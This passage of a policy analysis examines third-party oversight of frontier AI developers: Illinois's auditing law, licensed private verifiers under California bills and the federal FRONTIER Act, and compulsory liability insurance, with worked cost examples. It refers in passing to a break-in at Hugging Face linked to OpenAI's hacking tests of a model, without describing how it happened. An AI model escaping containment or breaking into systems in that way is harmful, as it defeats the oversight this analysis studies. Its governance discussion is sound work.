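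### Protection for employees who report problems

Staff see what happens all year, while an auditor visits for only a few weeks or months. The Act prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. At OpenAI, such a channel might have brought the late-May warnings to the board, though quarterly reporting could easily have been too slow to prevent the July break-in.

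The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on other laws. The protection applies to reports made to state and federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not apply to reports made to the outside auditor, although an employee may be the only person who can tell the auditor which documents to ask for. The Act also does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, so an employee fired in retaliation would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, such as under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

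### Whether there is anyone to hire

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the bill, arguing that no credible profession of AI auditors exists yet. The objection has some force because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that refers to a detailed set of rules in financial auditing. Frontier AI safety has no equivalent rules, and the Act does not create an organization to write them, license auditors or inspect their work. In October, LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of AI audits.

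The usual reply is that a mandate creates the profession, because few firms will train auditors without the clients that a legal duty guarantees. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then, which would also give auditors practice. The White House accord should add to demand before 2028.

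Gujarat's mandate did create a market for auditors, but that market rewarded cheap and lenient work. The reply therefore addresses CCIA's worry about the number of auditors better than its worry about their credibility, which would depend on somebody checking the auditors. Waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits is also a problem, because auditors can hardly gain experience with frontier developers that refuse them access.

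### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315. On a favourable reading, they are careful companies that want their rivals to face the same checks. Their support also makes CCIA's objection look less urgent, since two of the companies that will need auditors think they can find them.

A more sceptical reading is that the law requires little of them. Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, and either could easily afford an audit. They will choose their auditors, write the standards those auditors apply and redact the results. A modest state law may also help them argue against stricter ones, or serve as a template for Congress. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years.

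Both readings may be partly right, and support for this law can't show which matters more. The companies' response to California would be better evidence. Bauer-Kahan's bill there would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so companies could no longer choose their examiners. If the state also set baseline standards, companies would lose the power to decide what they are held to.

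## Licensed private verifiers in California and in the FRONTIER Act

Some reformers would let AI companies keep choosing their examiners, but only from private firms licensed by the government. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in 2019 in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve it, and requires AI companies to hire one of them.

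Their worked example was commercial drones, whose vision software an attacker can fool with doctored images. A government might cap the rate of accidents from such attacks without specifying how to prevent them. One private regulator might make its clients test their software against thousands of doctored images, while another monitored the drones in flight. Officials would count the accidents, compare the rates and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the cap, without having to keep up with the technology.

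Hadfield has since developed the idea, with Clark in 2023 and more recently with Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Bills based on it call the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Counting accidents works less well for the risks these bills address. Drones may crash often enough to show which regulator is better, but a good AI verifier and a bad one could have equally clean records until the first catastrophe. Officials would have to judge an IVO largely by its methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let them do without.

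### Competition in quality or in leniency

A verifier that finds a faster or cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour can undercut its rivals, so competition should encourage better methods. Private firms could also pay enough to attract people from the AI companies. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the federal bill, argues that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers may be just as keen to avoid a strict verifier, and King relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers rigorous.

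Experience elsewhere gives some reason to worry about competition among verifiers. Car owners in New York State choose the garage that tests their car's emissions. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied more than 28 million of these tests and reported in 2013 that garages facing more competition were more lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as Fitch, the third-largest credit rating agency, gained market share, its two bigger rivals issued higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults.

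Most motorists only want their car to pass, whereas an AI developer may also want to know about a flaw that could ruin the company. But the developer could hire a strict consultant to report privately and a lenient IVO to report to the government. The risk therefore depends on the most lenient licensed IVO. If four of five licensed IVOs are strict, a developer looking for an easy pass can still hire the fifth.

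### California's retreat from a legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would originally have rewarded developers for having their models certified by private verifiers approved by the state's attorney general. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

A shield like this gives companies a reason to seek certification without a mandate, but it weakens one of their main reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a developer installed a $200 million safeguard to avoid an expected court award of $500 million. If a certificate would defeat three lawsuits in four, the expected award falls to $125 million and skipping the safeguard becomes profitable. The certificate would then save the developer $375 million in expected awards, giving it a strong incentive to find a verifier willing to issue one. A strict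 verifier would still require the safeguard, but if the verifier were lenient, the public would lose much of the protection of the courts and get little from the audit.

SB 813 did not pass in 2025. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 replaced the shield with a voluntary scheme. A careful company can use an assessment to distinguish itself from rivals, which would ease the lemons problem if customers knew which verifiers were strict. But because the scheme is voluntary, careless companies can stay out unless large customers start to insist on an assessment.

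AB 1405, a related California bill, provides for a register of AI auditors. A register lists who is in the business but, unlike a licence, doesn't require anyone to judge whether an auditor is competent. OpenAI endorsed four bills that September, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for private verifiers, and Virginia has chosen a study.

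### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Congress is considering a scheme that would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs and set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. Larger developers would have all the duties of smaller ones and some of their own:

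| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

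King points out that a company with no revenue would fall outside the upper two tiers even if it had spent well over $10 billion. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power could therefore avoid the law altogether.

The yearly compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the bill explicitly gives auditors access to staff and computer systems. The federal minimum requirements could also mean that a developer can't pass simply by setting itself an easy standard. The bill is less clear about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted report, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

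The IVO does the adequacy assessment, which covers management, monitoring and safeguards as well as the framework. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its assessment would include models that the company uses only internally. An IVO at OpenAI could therefore have examined the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, which might help while experts are scarce, but it would remain responsible for that work.

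Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, an IVO assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An IVO could therefore fail a company that an Illinois auditor would have to pass.

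Suppose a model is expected to produce $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. An extra safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the chance of disaster, cutting expected damage by $50 billion, but the developer can pass without it. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which would normally include such a cheap precaution.

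The bill's formula also allows more risk as the expected benefits of a model grow. If those benefits rose to $5 trillion, a model could pass with almost a 50 per cent chance of the $10 trillion disaster.

Any verdict would also depend on numbers that nobody knows well. In the first example, the model would fail if the chance of disaster were 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and METR's reviews show how hard it is to justify a figure like that. The forecast of benefits would probably come from the developer. The bill does not specify how to value a life, or whether it matters that the people who benefit are not the people at risk.

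Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have clinical trial results. IVOs would propose their own methods in their licence applications, so two of them could apply the same test to the same company and disagree. The Under Secretary could reduce such differences by setting detailed minimum requirements for assessments.

### What would happen to a finding

Suppose an IVO finds that a model will help make a virus if a user splits the request across ten conversations. It reports this as a serious weakness and recommends that the developer monitor accounts across conversations. The bill sets these deadlines:

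| Days after the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

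If the IVO found the weakness between regular reports and decided its last favourable verdict no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

Suppose the developer does nothing, replying that the monitoring would invade its customers' privacy, and the IVO signs an opinion that this response is inadequate. The developer has still met every deadline, and the bill does not list ignoring a recommendation as a punishable violation. The Under Secretary could order another assessment and might write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill sets no penalty for breaking those rules.

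The developer would risk a larger penalty if its own framework had promised this monitoring. Breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. By the deterrence condition, the full-year penalty is enough to deter a lapse worth $200 million if the chance of discovery is at least 55 per cent. The maximum in Illinois is $3 million per violation.

Officials could read the full report, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought too broad. The bill requires a decision within 30 days but does not specify what happens if the redaction is found improper.

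### Emergency orders

If the IVO decided that the virus weakness posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Read literally, the bill might let the Secretary use this power early, although the word "imminent" suggests it is only for the last moment. The bill's definition includes a "present" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A court would probably have to decide whether the Secretary can act early. Fathom has asked Congress for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent, so that the Secretary would not need to stretch the definition.

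The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but could not normally go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Breaking an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

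In 2026 the White House privately asked OpenAI to limit access to a model. Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through an order with stated reasons. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

The bill gives less protection against the government's own use of AI. It excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an IVO would not have to assess what the Pentagon does with a model. The exclusion could cover everything the Pentagon does under the "any lawful use" contracts it wants. The Secretary of Commerce, who would decide on emergency orders, serves the same president as the defense secretary.

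### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire its own IVO. Factories in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, who misreported the factories' pollution. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

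The bill's main safeguard is the licence. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and would have to write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. Those rules might cap the share of income that an IVO could earn from one client. The bill itself holds compliance auditors to the same rules on fees and financial interests as Illinois does, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to future officials, even though the IVOs' examination is more important.

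The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. But the developer could still hire a different IVO next time. A listed American company that changes its financial auditor must disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The bill has no similar rule for IVOs.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like Gujarat's backchecks. But the bill does not require these assessments, or require a different IVO to carry them out.

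Few companies would qualify as very large, so each client would matter greatly to an IVO. If six developers divided their business equally among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients and, by the earlier arithmetic, would need to face a 50 per cent chance of exposure to stay honest. Occasional checks would not create that much risk, though repeating every assessment might.

Letting developers choose their verifiers has advantages. A developer can reject a verifier that is incompetent or works closely with its main competitor. If officials assigned verifiers, they could send a hostile one to a company they disliked, a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A random draw from the licensed firms, paid for by a levy on developers, would avoid both problems. Verifiers would still have to compete for licences, and levy money could go to those whose findings held up best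 as a reward.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the industry. These reports would give Congress some warning of problems in the IVO market. The first would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before any IVO had finished an assessment.

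### Losing a licence after a catastrophe

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the bill's standard. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not implementing it. Freedman praises the bill for making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

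Revoking an IVO's licence is a weak deterrent when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose an IVO keeps $10 million a year in fees by being lenient, but this raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the IVO a licence worth $200 million, its expected loss from leniency is $2 million a year, which is less than the fees it keeps. The expected loss to everyone else is $500 million a year.

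The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations under the bill and followed the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations would be immune even from those suits. Without this protection, which SB 813 had originally offered to developers, fear of lawsuits might put firms off the work. But the bill also has no fines for IVOs that mislead the government, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty.

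Revoking a licence could do more good before a catastrophe than after one. Officials would also have to revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. A model can fail the benefit test without having hurt anyone, so an extra assessment or a near miss might expose a weak verifier in time.

Revoking an IVO's license after a disaster would stop it from misjudging its other clients, although its staff could move to another firm. Officials might also hesitate to remove one of only a few IVOs. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to a large tax shelter fraud, but American prosecutors agreed not to put it on trial if it paid $456 million and reformed. Arthur Andersen's collapse had left only four big audit firms, and many observers thought prosecutors feared losing another.

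Under the exception for IVOs that gave a warning, a verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every report. Officials would then have trouble finding the serious ones.

### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, which King argues could impose duplicate or even contradictory duties. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer law. Their attorneys general could sue developers under the federal law and choose to receive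 incident reports and IVO reports.

The bill sets no delayed start date for displacing state duties, but most of its federal duties would start after a delay. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties it displaced could end that day. Developers would not need a federal framework or compliance audit until March 2028, two months after Illinois was due to start its own. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in January 2028, the biggest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

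SB 813's voluntary scheme would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it places no obligation on developers, but Bauer-Kahan's proposal to have California assign evaluators to large developers probably would not. The Act could therefore prevent a state from testing the obvious alternative to letting developers choose their verifiers.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter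 against its pre-emption of state laws. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the pre-emption provision.

The revision won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but described the new bill as by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a list of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office that also includes several reservations. AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Encode, an advocacy group, said important issues remained.

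Fathom's support is unsurprising, though it says it takes no donations from companies, including AI developers. OpenAI's position is more revealing because the company would have to submit to the assessments. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements. A week later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill, and it would gain from the end of separate state rules.

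Some critics want a stronger bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the Under Secretary's office would be unprepared and short of resources. The earlier draft would have put CAISI in charge of the IVOs and authorised $100 million a year for it. The new bill has no comparable budget, although almost everything in it depends on the people who grant the licences. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

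OpenAI published a similar plan in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it because its audits and risk tests would rely on methods that do not yet exist. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act's benefit test, but less to the factual checks that an IVO could already make.

LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the bill still with two House committees in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee that summer had reached the House floor. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so some of the July provisions may change. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors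 will have to introduce it again.

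## Compulsory insurance as an alternative to audits chosen by the developer

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that wrongly cleared a dangerous company could lose its licence but would pay for almost none of the damage. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would instead have the checking done by an insurer, which would have to pay for the damage. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that private bodies should do the checking, but expects those that depend on developers for repeat business to be lenient.

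### What developers would have to buy

Each developer would have to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a company harms. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims. Weil gives no dollar figure for the minimum. The insurer would judge whether a model was safe, using its own specialists or an outside firm it hired, so officials would not have to.

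The insurer could demand fixes as a condition of cover and would keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company instead of a single model. Ordinary updates would fall under the existing policy, but a new frontier training run, a release of a model's weights or unexpected new abilities would make the insurer reassess the risk.

Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer releases the model. They usually charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a developer could save money by being easier to examine.

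Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body, as a precedent. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when electrical faults burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people an appliance might injure are mostly its buyers, whereas a rogue AI model may attack a company that never bought it.

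Insurers only have to pay what a court would make the developer pay, which may be little. According to an essay in the magazine Noema, victims generally have to prove a lack of reasonable care, which courts interpret narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that took the usual precautions might likewise owe nothing for building a dangerous model.

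*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours strict liability for AI catastrophes, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could raise potential victims' own insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

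### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.

Suppose a developer worth $30 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident for which it would be fully liable. A safeguard costing $350 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. That would reduce expected damage by $800 million a year, more than twice what the safeguard costs. Now suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover, which Trout estimates is about the most a single company could buy. The insurer would pay the first $20 billion and the developer the next $30 billion.

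| Arrangement | Money at stake | What the developer saves each year by installing the safeguard | Does it install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $30 billion | $240 million | No |
| Insurance, with a lower premium for the safeguard | $50 billion | $400 million | Yes |
| Insurance, with the same premium either way | $50 billion | $240 million | No |

Insurance gives the developer a reason to add the safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it is there. Otherwise, as Shavell found, insurance can make the developer less careful. If the premium is fixed, an insured developer would pay nothing extra for a $10 billion accident that it would otherwise have to pay for itself. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard, and insurers try to limit it by making the client pay part of each loss.

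Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem matters much for the largest developers. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have survived a $20 billion bill. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising money from investors, but smaller start-ups probably could not have. However, the $20 billion figure reflects how much insurers can cover, not how much damage an accident could do. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

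Trout thinks the way companies behave is a better reason to make insurance compulsory. Founders tend to be optimistic, managers move on after a few years, and a company racing its rivals may ignore a 1 per cent risk. Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for that risk every year through its premium.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In the illustration, half of the $100 billion would remain unpaid even with insurance. Weil would address such losses by making companies pay for near misses. If a developer's conduct caused a small harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

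Suppose there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe. The developer would have to be charged $2.5 billion per near miss to make up for the unpaid $50 billion, and it can afford that. The safeguard would cut the expected number of near misses from 0.20 to 0.04 a year, saving the developer another $400 million. Together with the $400 million from the table, that equals the full $800 million benefit to society.

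The calculation depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe, which nobody knows for AI. American courts would also resist such awards. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, although judges may also consider the harm that was likely to result. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face caused $10 million of damage, a ratio of nine to one would limit the punitive award to $90 million.

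Large awards would also give companies a reason not to look for near misses. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins and published what it found. A company that could owe $2.5 billion for each one it found might search less thoroughly, unless the law also required it to search and someone outside the company checked that it had.

### Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Steam boilers are a famous case of inspection by insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,000 people. Its engineers examined boilers before and after the company insured them. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades. But Massachusetts also introduced legal rules for boilers in 1907, a national engineering code followed in 1915, and manufacturers used better steel, so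 we can't tell from the decline alone how much insurers contributed.

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because accidents are rare but can be enormous. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and nobody would sell it to them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry cover and promised government money for larger losses, and insurers formed a pool to provide this cover. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge if they find weaknesses. The pool's ratings of plants broadly agree with the government regulator's reports, according to Trout.

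The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. An official 1975 report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger cautiously, but weaker evidence that they made reactors safer. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, but after that accident the government tightened its rules and the industry created its own inspection body.

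Studies of more common accidents can measure the effect of insurance more directly. In 2011 Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent when one American state stopped paying for clean-ups and owners had to rely on private insurers. The insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that requiring Texas oil and gas producers to insure against environmental costs reduced the damage done by small firms.

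Insurance has not always reduced harm. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance increased road deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Trout cites two Chinese studies of pollution insurance, one of which found that insured firms did worse, while the other found at most a small improvement. Insurance worked well for fuel tanks, where insurers could see a tank's age and type and learn from many past leaks, but AI insurers lack comparable indicators of risk and have few past losses to learn from.

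### The insurance market in 2026

Weil wants insurers to take on more AI risk, but many are trying to reduce their exposure. Most older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. In January 2026 an American firm that drafts standard policy wording introduced optional clauses excluding injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have few past losses on which to base prices.

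*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that, by the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states. The figure may overstate how far insurers have pulled back, because some have secured the right to use an exclusion but have not used it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use one. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI.

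These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Developers' problem is that nobody sells them enough cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times story that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In the earlier illustration, the safeguard would reduce the expected claims on a $300 million policy by only $2.4 million a year, so no plausible discount on the policy would persuade a developer to spend $350 million on the safeguard.

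Specialist insurers offer even less. Armilla covers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re, a much larger company, agrees a target error rate with the client and pays if the AI system performs worse. All three mainly serve businesses that sell or use particular AI products, so their experience may be of little use in judging catastrophic risk at a frontier developer.

AIUC insures only clients that meet AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a named policyholder in February. This resembles Weil's plan on a small scale. AIUC would lose money if its standard were too weak, but it would lose customers if the standard were too strict. It is too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

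AIUC also led a report in July which said that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in policies that neither mentioned the risk nor charged for it. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and large insurers helped write the report, but AIUC sells the replacement cover and gains if buyers believe the figure.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fear that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated. They expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. That market took about 20 years to mature, and most of its policies still limit or exclude coverage for the largest catastrophes.

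### Insurers need verification too

Weil would use insurers instead of licensed verifiers. CSIS argues that insurers cannot set sensible prices until somebody verifies what their clients do, and recommends licensing verifiers to do this. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, sponsored the CSIS report, but insurers describe the same difficulty. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the organisers found that insurers were "remote" from their clients' use of AI and collected little data about it.

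An insurer would need much the same access as an auditor but would get it more easily, because a developer legally required to have insurance would have to satisfy at least one insurer. METR, by contrast, depends on Anthropic's permission. The testers would also work for the insurer, which could lose money from a mistake, so the future business in the auditor's inequality would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

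The developer would still choose the insurer, however, and could look for one that asked fewer questions. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. But when accidents are rare, those losses can take a long time to come. Suppose an insurer provides $2 billion of cover against an accident with a 1 per cent chance each year. It needs $20 million a year in premiums to break even. A rival that charges $10 million and skips the inspections has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without a claim (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). By then it would have collected $200 million, and the managers who set the price might have retired.

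Cyber insurance shows that insurers can profit without making their clients much safer. In 2017, despite two huge attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about $32 in claims for every $100 of premiums. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the industry, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking little about security. Insurers also had little data because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and often kept them quiet. Incident reports required by the new state AI laws could help insurers of AI developers avoid that problem.

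An insurer may also prefer hiding evidence of its client's carelessness to preventing an accident, because hiding it can be a cheaper way to reduce the damages the client has to pay. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers brought in lawyers whose methods kept victims from obtaining damaging findings. Weil would therefore require AI insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without required disclosure, a hospital group would learn only that some insurer had agreed to cover the developer.

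Trout thinks whether compulsory insurance achieved anything would depend on the details of the law. If it let companies buy small policies with many exclusions, insurers would compete for the business and learn about the risks only as claims came in. The richest developers would use "captives", insurance companies that they own, so no outsider would lose money by misjudging the developers' risks. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to buy insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover each against named catastrophes, and would ban captives owned by a single company.

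Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. But Trout expects that no insurer would volunteer to cover more than about $500 million. Weil says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the developer's own carelessness, but not if insurers refuse everyone because they know too little about the risk.

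To avoid such a refusal, Trout suggests that developers jointly own an insurer, with the government threatening to make existing insurers form a pool if the developers don't. Each developer would then share the cost of its rivals' accidents and so have a reason to insist that they be careful. But the developers would own the company that inspects them, and might agree on standards that suited them all. They would also have to let the insurer's staff see secrets that they keep from one another.

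No private insurer could cover the worst disasters. If a policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion. Weil acknowledges that in such events an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests, among other things, copying a later addition to the nuclear scheme, under which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. He also wants public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. That oversight would require government experts who could judge those risks for themselves, so Weil's plan removes the need for such experts only for accidents that insurers can afford to cover.

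## Verifying an AI agreement between rival states

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. None of these accounts quotes a written text of the military agreement.

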